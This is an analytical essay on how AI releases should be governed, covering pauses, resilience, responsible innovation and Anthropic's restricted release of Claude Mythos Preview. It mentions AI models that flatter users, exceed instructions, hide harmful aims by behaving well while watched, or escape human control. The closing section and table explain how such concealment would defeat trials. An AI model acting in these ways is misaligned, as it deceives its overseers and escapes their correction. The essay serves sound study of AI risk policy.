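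A number would probably not be much better, though. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nobody has the past cases or the precise models needed to estimate such a probability, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. That is true, but a company that releases a model is making a judgment about the risk whether or not it publishes a number. In the example, a company that chose a full release without a trial would be acting as if the chance of harm were below 20%. Publishing the estimate would at least let others dispute it.

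The main argument against precaution is that delay also harms people. Patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped find, and rivals may overtake a company that stops. Soft Machines argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible too. Collman and colleagues would reply that society can recover from a few years of lost benefits but not from human extinction. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, but someone who thinks it much less likely could still accept their criticism of the companies.

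A pause is easier to defend than a permanent ban, but its value depends on what people learn during it. Suppose the company in the example pauses for a year and loses a tenth of the possible benefits. If researchers use the year to find out for certain whether the model is harmful, the company can release it if it is harmless and withhold it otherwise, which gives an expected value of 0.8 × 90 = 72. If they learn nothing, the company faces the same decision a year later, with less to gain.

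A company also has to be able to afford a pause. An early version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to managing its plans and finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Collman and colleagues criticise Anthropic for dropping that commitment, and their criticism is stronger now that the company owes so much for computing.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to harm. Unlike strict liability, which makes companies pay after a harm, resilience means preparing beforehand so that harm does less damage. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They also doubt that anyone can identify most of AI's risks before deployment.

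Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and help for software developers in using AI for defence. Many of these work even if nobody predicts a particular attack. For example, controls on dangerous biological materials can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot, a website or a textbook. But they think restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because a single flaw in one model could affect every product built on it.

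If this kind of preparation cut the loss in the example from 400 to 200, a full release without a trial would have an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Resilience therefore helps even when a trial would provide no new information.

But some harms may leave no time to adapt. Collman and colleagues note that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Society could survive that delay because each crash had limited effects, but it might not survive a similar delay in developing protections against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control.

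Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that resilience includes preparing before the first disaster, and that stockpiles and disease monitoring would help in a pandemic of any origin. Their reply is weaker for an AI system beyond human control, because they mostly think such a system is unlikely. Their approach therefore depends on a forecast, though it is meant to reduce the need for forecasts. They recognise part of this difficulty, saying that most of their measures would help whatever AI turns out to be like, but that releasing open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

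### Responsible innovation

Another group of researchers wants to change how companies and governments choose what to develop in the first place. The best-known version is the framework for "responsible innovation" that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published in 2013. It has four dimensions:

- **Anticipation:** exploring what might happen, including unintended effects, without trying to predict what will.
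- **Reflexivity:** examining one's own aims and assumptions.
- **Inclusion:** listening to the public and to a wide range of other people early on.
- **Responsiveness:** changing direction as a result.

Suppose a company is designing a companion chatbot. Its staff might imagine a user who gradually stops seeing friends (anticipation), and ask why they count longer conversations as a success (reflexivity). They could invite counsellors and lonely people to discuss the design (inclusion), and then measure success differently or drop the product (responsiveness). These steps would prepare the staff to notice dependence and to decide in advance what to do about it, though they still would not know how many users will become dependent. Anticipatory governance, a related idea, has the same aim.

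This approach might have alerted the British government to emotional attachment to chatbots, which its 2023 papers missed. A few regular users of companion chatbots could have told officials about it.

It is less clear that the approach works quickly enough or changes important decisions. Anthropic put a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on general release nine weeks after announcing the preview, which is very little time to recruit a panel of citizens, inform them and hear their conclusions. Genus and Stirling report criticism that public engagement remains marginal because the people in charge make the main commitments elsewhere, often earlier. Organisers may also choose participants in ways that support decisions they have already made.

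Companies could partly solve the problem of speed by discussing a whole class of products at once, such as companions for teenagers, instead of each model separately. Ensuring that these discussions influence companies' decisions is harder. A panel that can only advise may give a company useful ideas, but it can't stop a product that the company has strong financial reasons to sell. Genus and Stirling conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. For AI, this would probably mean giving a public body the power to delay a release.

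### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help software developers repair their products or help criminals attack them. Anthropic restricted access for this reason, although its own scaling policy did not require it to.

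Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic and about 50 partners soon found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update. If the company had kept the model to itself, the flaws would still have existed, but fewer people would have been working to fix them.

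In June the programme grew to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026). On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Unlike the trial in the example, the restricted release was mainly a response to a danger that Anthropic had already identified. It was closer to resilience than to a search for unknown harms, because it gave defenders a head start that would reduce the damage from a later release. The head start helped only to the extent that people could repair flaws in that time. Anthropic reported in an update that progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them. Suppose partners find 1,000 serious flaws a week and developers fix 300. After nine weeks, 6,300 known flaws remain unfixed, and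 anyone with a similar model could find them.

Anthropic could not have kept the advantage for long anyway. When it announced the expansion, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also suggests that the danger was less clear than Anthropic's early statements implied. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Even so, nine weeks was a short delay to accept for reducing a danger of uncertain size.

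The restriction did little to reduce dangers inside Anthropic, where staff had been using an early version of the model since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic was worried enough about internal use to hold a 24-hour alignment review beforehand, the first time it had done so. It later found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model's abilities, and it said it was not confident that it had found them all.

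Security specialists are also a poor sample of the public. The partners were using the model to look for flaws in software, so they could have gone through the whole programme without noticing if it made lonely people more dependent on it. A limited release that is a very good test for one kind of harm can therefore be useless for detecting another.

### Which harms show in time

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recommends considering what people know about a risk separately from what they can do to control it. It finds that risks are among the hardest to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from broad, loosely defined technological capabilities. Many of AI's risks fit both descriptions. The following table considers knowledge and control separately for some of these risks.

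| Harm | Would a trial show it in time? | Could the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model often flatters users or exceeds its instructions | Usually, if someone checks | Mostly, though not what people have already done on its advice |
| A chatbot worsens rare mental-health crises | Only in a large trial with a comparison group | It can prevent new cases, but may not be able to undo the harm |
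| Criminals use a model to break into computers | Partly, since they hide what they do and may not be in the trial | It can cut off their access, but can't recover stolen data |
| Someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon | Probably not, since the first clear sign could be an outbreak | No |
| People misuse a model whose weights are public | Perhaps, but only after they have copies | No |
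| Young workers lose opportunities, or people lose skills | Not in a short trial | Only slowly, and not by the company alone |
| A model hides harmful aims while people are watching | Probably not | Perhaps not, if it has gained access to other systems |

The case for iterative deployment is therefore strong for common faults in models that a company hosts. For rare crises, the case depends on running larger and longer trials than companies usually do. A company can also make some irreversible releases reversible at first. If it offers a model through its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, it can withdraw the model if misuse appears during that time.

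A trial is unsuitable for biological weapons risks because a single failure could be a catastrophe. Companies can instead test models for the relevant abilities under controlled conditions and restrict access, while governments control materials and prepare for outbreaks. Society can respond to harms to employment and skills because they develop slowly, but only if someone starts measuring them before most people depend on the product.

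A model that hides harmful aims is the hardest case, because a trial can make the decision worse. Suppose the company in the example believes that its trial would reveal 90% of harmful models. After a trial with no problems, it would lower its estimated chance of harm from 20% to about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82) and expect a full release to gain about 88. But if a harmful model would always behave well during the trial, the chance of harm is still 20%, and the expected value of the release is still zero.
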